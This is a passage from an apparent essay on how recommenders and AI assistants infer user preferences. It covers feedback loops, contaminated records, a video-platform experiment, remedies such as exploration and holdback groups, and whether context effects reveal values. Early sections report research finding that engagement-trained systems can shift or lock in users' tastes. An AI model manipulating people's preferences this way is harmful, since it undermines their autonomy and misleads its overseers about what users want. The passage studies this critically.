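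In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) studied how a person's interest in something changes when a service keeps showing it to them. They proved that, under mild assumptions, the interest will at some point swing arbitrarily far from where it began. It will go to an extreme and stay there only if it also tends to keep growing once it is high and keep falling once it is low. This condition rules out boredom, so the proof is better evidence of what could happen than of what usually does. In their simulations, every method except random recommendation quickly narrowed the feed to the five items that clicks reinforced most.

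In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes changed in response to what they saw. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement pushed the whole group's tastes towards one point. A short-sighted recommender did the same to a lesser degree, so a system can change people's tastes without planning ahead. With random recommendations, tastes stayed more varied and drifted the other way.

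Training can also reward this influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that common methods treat a person's preferences as fixed, and so can favour systems that change those preferences or lock them in. For example, a user who wants only short answers is easier to please than one whose wishes vary.

The evidence from real people is thinner. Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence occurs in practice. In Akbulut and colleagues' five-day trial of relationship advice from chatbots, people came to find it more acceptable to seek care and friendship from chatbots. Those who used the version with memory, or the one with no personal information, also became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. But most of the changes over time happened both with and without personalisation.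 Everyone used a chatbot, so the trial can't separate the effect of the conversations from the effect of answering the same questions again. It also didn't test whether a wrong inference about someone can come true.

### How records become contaminated

A system can also mislead itself without changing anyone. The simplest way is to count the same evidence twice. Leo's 15-point evening gap, combined with the assistant's prior, gave an estimate of 5 points. Suppose the assistant saves that estimate in its notes and later combines it with the same log, as if the two were independent. The estimate rises to 7.5 points. After k readings of one log, it is

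15 × 25k/(25k + 50)

which gives 9 points after three readings and 12.5 after ten. The assistant has undone most of the shrinkage and become more certain, with no new choices from Leo. A chatbot that rarely deletes inferred traits from its stored profile, like the one in the MirageBench pilot, has plenty of opportunity to make this mistake.

The user's behaviour can also feed the error back to the system, as with the assistant in the first section that put the short answer first after six o'clock. If Leo has no preference but picks the first answer 60% of the time, and the long answer comes first at other times of day, he will pick short answers 60% of the time in the evening and 40% otherwise. That 20-point gap will last as long as the assistant orders answers this way but, unlike an acquired habit, will disappear as soon as it stops.

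*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated 100 users whose tastes were fixed, so only their behaviour could change. When the researchers trained the recommenders once, similar users' choices became slightly more alike than their tastes justified, but the effect faded. When they retrained the recommenders after every round on all the earlier data, the excess similarity kept growing, with no matching gain in how much users valued what they chose. The users who lost the most value tended to be those whose behaviour had converged most.

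Chaney and colleagues also warn that testing on held-out data doesn't solve this problem. If one recommender shaped all the records, the test is biased towards new recommenders that resemble it.

### What happened when a video service told people to sleep

A large field experiment suggests that missing evidence and feedback through the data can both matter on a real service. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to reduce late-night use with clips of celebrities telling viewers to go to bed. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed 200,000 users. Half came from a randomly chosen group for whom the recommender boosted these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. until one appeared in the user's feed. About 18% of the treated group received a clip during the campaign, compared with 2% of the others.

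Night-time use in the treated group rose by 14.75% that week instead of falling, and total use rose by 2.18%. Eight weeks after the campaign ended, night-time use was still 3.6% higher.

Luo and colleagues believe that the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity videos. It rarely showed them these videos, so they had little chance to show their interest, a process the paper calls "self-censoring". The boosted clips forced the system to explore, and users' reactions then changed its later recommendations. In support of this, the mix of videos shifted for weeks after the boost ended, mostly towards categories that fans of celebrity videos already tended to see.

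Random assignment provides strong evidence that the campaign increased use, but the reason is less certain. The researchers used what the recommender showed people afterwards to infer what it had learned. Celebrity videos' share of recommendations rose by only 1.5% of its original level in the campaign week, while the share of games rose by nearly 4%. A single clip also seems to have almost doubled night-time use among people who saw it because of the boost, which is a large effect to attribute to better recommendations. Some users may have got into the habit of staying up and then seen more of what the service usually shows at night, in which case the users changed as well as the recommender.

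Other field evidence is mixed. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) notes that even large experiments on recommenders have reached opposite conclusions. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that experiments on live services are usually short and constrained by the companies that run them, while simulations can run for as long as researchers like but depend on their assumptions. The proofs establish that a system can get stuck on a false belief, and the simulations show plausible ways this could happen, but it is still unknown how often assistants get stuck on false beliefs about individual users.

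### What would break the loops

No single remedy deals with all three problems, and most of them ask something of the user.

| Remedy | What it helps with | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration floor | Missing evidence | Some answers that look worse in advance |
| Randomised holdback group | Detecting changed people and contaminated records | Its members miss any real benefit |
| Logged action probabilities | Contaminated records | Little, beyond the storage of more data |
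| Expiry dates on inferences | Limiting how long a mistake lasts | Having to show real preferences again |
| Asking the user | Missing evidence | Interruptions and personal questions |

An exploration floor sets a minimum probability for each option. HeartSteps, for example, never let the chance of a suggestion fall below 0.2. With a floor of 10%, giving Nadia 100 more long answers takes 1,000 low-mood occasions, or more than 16 months at two occasions a day. Recovery usually starts much sooner. Long answers do suit her better, so their average will typically climb back to 50% after about eight exploratory trials, or 80 occasions. After 100 trials, there is about a 3% chance that short answers still have the better record.

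If the assistant was right and long answers were 10 points worse, this floor would give Nadia one extra unsatisfying answer in every hundred. If it was wrong, never exploring would give her ten. Ignoring recovery time, the floor is worthwhile unless the assistant is more than 90% sure it is right. This assumes all bad answers are equally bad, which may not be true for someone who is exhausted or upset. Slivkins and colleagues also point out that exploration can be unfair when one user bears the risk and later users get most of the benefit, though Nadia would at least benefit from her own trials.

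On a large service, exploration can reduce average engagement very little. In a live test described in *Online Matching* (2023), exploring newly uploaded videos reduced overall user engagement by about 0.05%. The benefit is harder to measure because, in an ordinary experiment, the comparison group can also see whatever the exploring group has discovered. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) avoids this problem by splitting the content as well as the users. For example, 5% of users explore their own 5% of the videos.

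Occasional trials can mislead, though. Fudenberg and Levine imagine two countries that both grant monopolies to attract a foreign investor. Whenever one country stops, the investor moves everything to the other, so competition appears to drive investment away. If both stopped, the investor would stay and both countries would be better off. Similarly, one long answer after months of short ones may annoy Nadia because it is unexpected, even if she would soon prefer getting long answers regularly.

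Exploration may also fail to help when tastes are changing or the model is wrong. Jiang and colleagues found that random exploration usually slows the drift of tastes to extremes but can speed it up by revealing which items a person can be drawn into fastest. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) explains that a learner whose model leaves out the truth can keep false beliefs despite constant experimentation. If phone use drives Leo's choices and the model doesn't include it, varying the length of his answers won't reveal that.

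A randomised holdback group consists of users for whom the system doesn't act on its inferences. A developer could switch off mood-based answer lengths for a random tenth of users for three months, then show everyone both lengths in random order for a week. If the treated users still chose short answers on low-mood days more often than the holdback group, the treatment had changed them. If the difference disappeared at once, the earlier log had mostly recorded the assistant's own behaviour. The holdback group needs its own model, since one trained on everybody's data would be contaminated by the treated users. The comparison measures average effects, so it can't show whether the assistant is right about Nadia.

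Carroll and colleagues try to catch such changes before deployment. They train a model on past interactions to forecast how a new recommender would shift people's tastes, then penalise departures from "safe shifts", such as the changes expected under random recommendations. This worked in their simulation and avoids testing the recommender on users, but it also penalises any harmless change not included in the safe shifts.

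Logging is the easiest remedy. Chaney and colleagues advise developers to record at least what the system was doing when each choice was made. Randomising that behaviour a little and recording the probabilities is better still, because the developer can then reweight the choices, as in the pet example. Suppose Leo's assistant puts the short answer first in 90% of evening choices and 10% of others. Because Leo tends to pick the first answer, he chooses the short one 58% of the time in the evening and 42% at other times. Reweighting removes this false gap of 16 points by returning both figures to 50%. It fails if the assistant never varies the order, and it can't undo a real change in taste.

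An expiry date makes the assistant drop an inference after, say, 90 days unless new evidence supports it. That evidence has to come from choices the inference didn't influence, or the renewal will be automatic. Any notes or summaries based on the inference have to expire too. Even then, an assistant that starts again with five trials has a 32% chance of making the same mistake about Nadia, so expiry limits how long the mistake lasts without making it less likely. Users with real context effects also have to demonstrate them again.

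The assistant could instead ask: "I've been keeping answers short when you seem low. Would you like me to carry on?" It could learn as much from one honest "no" as from dozens of exploratory trials. But asking reveals to Nadia that the assistant has been judging her mood, and she may not know how she would feel about long answers she hasn't seen for months. If the short answers have changed what she likes, her "yes" would be sincere but partly a result of the original mistake. The assistant should therefore store her reply with its date and a record of the answers she had been receiving, and not treat it as confirmation that it had been right.

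## Does a context effect that replicates reveal a value?

Suppose an assistant drafts two versions of each reply Rosa sends to her colleagues, one gentle and one harsh, and she picks which to send. She picks the harsh version 20% of the time when rested and 70% when tired. The gap has reappeared on held-out data, and the developer has ruled out confounders such as more irritating emails arriving late in the day. Tiredness therefore changes which version Rosa picks.

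Tiredness may change how blunt Rosa chooses to be without changing what she wants. She may want to be blunter when she is tired and not regret it. She may be making a mistake that she would take back in the morning. Or she may always want to be blunt but manage it only when she is too tired to be polite, in which case her rested choices are the mistakes.

In the choice formula, with harsh as option A, d is −1.39 and b is 2.23. If her rested choices are right, b is the sum of a change in what she wants, v, and a change in her errors, e:

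v + e = 2.23

Rosa prefers the harsh version when tired if v is above 1.39, but if v is lower, she still prefers the gentle one and is choosing badly. More choices would measure the sum more precisely, but they would never show how much of it is v.

### Why behaviour and simplicity are not enough

Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this problem. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. Together these produce the person's policy π, meaning what they do in every situation:

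p(R) = π

The observer is assumed to know π perfectly, so the difficulty is not a shortage of data. Even so, for any reward function at all, some planner would produce exactly the behaviour observed. For Rosa, the possible explanations include these:

| What Rosa wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Exactly what she does in each situation | Perfectly |
| Nothing | She would act this way whatever she wanted |
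| The opposite of what she does | As badly as possible |
| The reverse of her true wants | The reverse of how she truly chooses |

The last row works because the reversed planner, −p, does with any reward function what p does with the negative of that function. Given −R, it therefore does what p does given R.

Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, would probably not pick out the true one. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation. A program for any of the first three rows needs little more than a description of Rosa's behaviour, so these explanations are about as simple as any can be. A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify when each bias operates and how strongly. The fourth row's explanation is about as simple as the truth, since it adds only two minus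 signs.

That last step is an informal argument, and the whole result assumes a reasonable programming language. But the reversed explanation alone is enough to show that we can't use simplicity to distinguish what someone wants from the opposite. A system that acts on one of these explanations can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they err, which it can't learn from observation. People make such assumptions about each other all the time. One example in *Humans interpreting humans* is that drunk people are worse at carrying out long-term plans. With a similar assumption about tiredness, a learner would classify Rosa's harsh replies as mistakes. But judgments of rationality differ between cultures, and even one person's account of their own values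 can change with the order of the questions.

### Why bias is harder to remove than noise

If people made only random mistakes, a learner could average them out. Mindermann and Armstrong point out that people also make systematic mistakes, and that a method allowing only for random error goes wrong when someone repeats the same mistake.

One explanation of Rosa's log is that her preference never changes and she chooses noisily, picking the harsh version about 45% of the time overall. After 20 choices, half made when she was tired and half when she was rested, an explanation that includes tiredness typically fits about 14 times better. After 100 choices, it fits more than 500,000 times better, so the learner can reject noise as the only explanation.

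Two explanations remain. Either tiredness changes what Rosa wants, or it biases her choices. Each adds one number to the model, and both assign the same probability to every choice she makes, so neither is simpler or fits the data better.

Always treating such shifts as bias would answer the question, but it would also class the jazz listener's switch to podcasts as a mistake. *Three anchorings* compares three situations in which one detail changes the price someone puts on chocolate. It classes the first change as clearly a bias, the second as debatable and the third as clearly a preference. *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* describes four combinations of wants and biases that lead to the same bids for chocolate.

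Knowing how a person's mind works could help settle whether a replicated context effect reveals a value. *Anchoring vs Taste* separates bias from preference by the internal route through which a detail reaches the person's assessment. A log of choices doesn't record that route. The paper also describes an agent that behaves exactly as the person does but has the routes swapped, so its liking for nuts counts as the bias.

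### Is tiredness a frame or part of the option?

The economists Salant and Rubinstein record each choice together with its frame, but they warn that facts relevant to a rational assessment of the options are not frames. For example, a matchmaker who picks different men for different women is not inconsistent, because each pairing is a different outcome.

Recording the frame alongside the choice preserves information. In one of the framework's examples, a person has a fixed ranking of three options but picks the highest when in a good mood and the lowest when in a bad one. The pattern is simple if the moods are recorded, but without them no single ranking explains the choices, because the person never picks the middle option from all three but sometimes picks it over either of the others. A spurious mood effect would add a false entry to this record. The harm would depend on what the learner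 did next, because the framework describes choices without claiming that they show what is good for the person.

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) suggests a way to decide what counts as part of the option. A condition belongs to the option if it affects only how the person experiences the outcome, because it then stays the same when someone else makes the decision. A condition that concerns the act of choosing is not part of the option. When Rosa reads an answer while tired, she is tired whoever picked the answer, so "a short answer when tired" is a separate option. When she is tired while writing an email that a colleague will read tomorrow, her tiredness mainly affects how she chooses.

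This test is helpful but incomplete, because Rosa may also enjoy the relief of sending a harsh reply. *Decisions with Endogenous Frames* objects more generally that frames themselves matter for welfare.

The classification also determines what error a false effect causes. If tiredness is part of the option, a false effect leads the learner to infer a preference Rosa doesn't have. If tiredness is a frame, a false effect makes her choices appear to conflict and can hide a real preference.

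### Keeping only what no context reverses

Bernheim and Rangel rank option x above y only if the person never picks y when x is available, in any context the analyst accepts as a guide to the person's welfare. Rosa's choices conflict, so neither the gentle version nor the harsh one ranks above the other. If the assistant also drafted an insulting version and she never picked it, the gentle and harsh versions would both rank above it.

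This ranking never contradicts a choice made in an accepted context, and Bernheim and Rangel proved that it ranks more pairs of options than any other ranking with that property. It also has no cycles, provided that the accepted contexts cover every small set of options. But adding a context can only remove comparisons from the ranking, so a single false reversal deletes a real preference.

People's choices are noisy, so a learner would have to apply the rule to the option a person picks most often in each context. Suppose a user picks long answers 60% of the time in every context, and the log has 40 choices from each. In any one context, the user has about a 7% chance of picking short answers more often by chance alone. The probability of at least one such false reversal is 54% with ten separate contexts and 90% with 30, so a learner applying the rule can conclude less about what the user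 wants as it records more contexts.

Bernheim and Rangel allow the analyst to exclude contexts in which the person misunderstood the options, such as through poor attention or memory. They mention American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, which no one takes as a preference for being hit by a car. Evidence that Rosa misjudges how her colleagues will react when she is tired would similarly justify excluding her tired choices, leaving the gentle version ranked first.

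The analyst could also ignore rare exceptions, which would remove many false reversals. But Bernheim and Rangel object that there is no single correct way to count contexts, and that people may make their best choices under unusual conditions. A developer can instead test each reversal on held-out data before counting it. This protects real preferences from chance reversals, but if the test misses a real reversal, the developer will keep a ranking that the person sometimes rejects.

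### Modelling the mistake

In a later paper, *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, Rubinstein and Salant (2012) propose an explicit model of how people's choices depart from their preferences. In their example, someone sees options a, b and c in alphabetical order. The person's choices follow the ranking c, a, b on Mondays and a, c, b on Fridays, so Bernheim and Rangel's rule can't rank a against c.

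Suppose instead that the person takes the first option that is good enough, or the best one if none is. The standard for "good enough" can vary by day. On Mondays the person passes over a to reach c, so a must fall short of that day's standard while c meets it. On Fridays both are good enough, and the person takes a because it comes first. The person therefore prefers c.

If the Friday ranking is spurious, the conclusion that c is better survives, because it depends on the Monday ranking. But if the Monday ranking is spurious, the model can wrongly imply that a person who really prefers a prefers c. The approach also ignores how often each ranking appears, so one false pattern can count as much as a hundred real ones. Its conclusions are more definite than Bernheim and Rangel's, but their accuracy depends on the model of the mistake.

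### Learning from people who choose against the frame

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, study groups in which each person may make only one choice. In their example, 40% of customers let a company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do so when they have to opt out. They make four assumptions:

- The frame doesn't change what people want.
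- Which frame people see is unrelated to how they would choose.
- Anyone who would choose the same option under both frames prefers that option.
- The frame never pushes anyone in the opposite direction.

It follows that 40% would share their data under either policy, 35% would refuse under either, and 25% would accept the default. Among people whose choices don't depend on the frame, the share who prefer to share their data is

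0.40 / (0.40 + 0.35) ≈ 53%

The preferences of the other 25% are unknown, so the share for everyone lies between 40% and 65%. Assuming that these people resemble the rest would be risky. Goldin and Reck found in workplace pension data that sensitivity to the default was strongly related to wanting to enrol.

Small chance effects cause only a small error in the estimate. Suppose 60% of people prefer an option and the frame has no effect, but the samples happen to show 55% and 65%. The formula gives 61%. Confounding can cause a much larger error. Suppose a label has no effect on anyone, but a service shows one label to a group in which 90% like short answers and another to an equally large group in which 40% do. The formula gives 80%, although the true share is 65%, and it wrongly implies that half of these people follow the label.

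The method could be adapted to Rosa by treating each email as a separate chooser. She would answer 20% of emails harshly in either state, 30% gently in either state, and the other 50% according to how tired she was. The share of emails for which she really wants the harsh version would then lie between 20% and 70%, which doesn't show which version she usually wants. This also assumes that tiredness is a frame. Goldin and Reck note that someone who picks hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer shows no framing effect, because the season changes what the person wants. And if Rosa makes the same mistake whether tired or rested, the method would count it as a preference.

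### Asking which choices the person stands by

Another approach lets the person decide which choices count. Ferreira, in *Which choices merit deference?*, proposes relying on "confirmed choices", which are choices that people say they would want to make again. In his example, Norah picks an apple when choosing a snack a week ahead, but a Snickers bar on the day. Bernheim and Rangel's rule leaves the two unranked, and a rule that counts only carefully deliberated choices would probably favour the apple. Ferreira would ask Norah which of her choices she stands by, and would rank the Snickers higher if she confirmed that choice but not the apple.

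What people expect to choose often differs from what they want themselves to choose. Ferreira cites a study that asked 929 people about both for hypothetical choices, and the two answers differed in 28% of 7,302 cases.

The assistant could show Rosa her harsh replies the next morning and ask whether she would send them again. This could also expose some spurious effects, because she might disown choices she had made carelessly. Asking about particular emails would be better than asking about a supposed pattern, since a question like "Do you prefer to be harsher when tired?" could lead her to explain an effect that may not exist. Ferreira acknowledges that framing can affect self-reports. Asking in the morning also treats the rested Rosa's judgment as final, though she may be mistaken when rested rather than when tired.

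### Splitting, pooling and what is at stake

Wrongly splitting Rosa's preferences means treating her as wanting different things when tired and rested, although she doesn't. Wrongly pooling them means missing a real difference. Let S be the cost of wrongly splitting, P the cost of wrongly pooling, and q the probability that the difference reflects what she wants. Splitting has an expected cost of (1 − q)S and pooling has an expected cost of qP, so splitting is better when

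q > S/(S + P)

The costs depend on what the assistant will do. The relative costs below are invented, but they show how much the required probability can vary:

| Action | Cost of wrongly splitting | Cost of wrongly pooling | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a tired user the harsh draft first | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Send the harsh draft without asking | 19 | 1 | 95% |
| Offer an upset user comfort before advice | 1 | 4 | 20% |

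An error rate that is acceptable for arranging drafts on a screen would be far too high for sending them. When the decision is whether to offer comfort, a strict threshold could do more harm than a loose one, because a few unneeded kind words do less harm than cold advice to someone in distress.

Replication raises only one factor in q, the probability that the effect is real. Suppose one in ten of the effects that a developer tests is real, and the test passes 80% of real effects and 2.5% of false ones. An effect that passes has a 78% chance of being real. If there is a 60% chance that a real shift in Rosa's choices reflects what she wants, q is 0.78 × 0.6, or about 47%. Passing a second independent test would raise the chance that the effect is real to 99%, and q to 59%. That is enough to show her the harsh draft first, but q can't exceed 60% however many more tests the effect passes.

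A different kind of evidence could raise that limit. Suppose Rosa would stand by a harsh reply the next morning 90% of the time if tiredness changes what she wants, and 30% of the time if it only leads her into mistakes. If she stood by one such reply, the probability that tiredness changes what she wants would rise from 60% to 82%. The assistant could collect this evidence with little inconvenience by holding the replies she writes when tired until morning, unless the email was urgent.

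Wrongly splitting also does more harm if the assistant offers only the harsh draft. Rosa, like Nadia, would then have no chance to correct the mistake, so the assistant should require a much higher probability that splitting is right than when it only puts the harsh draft first.
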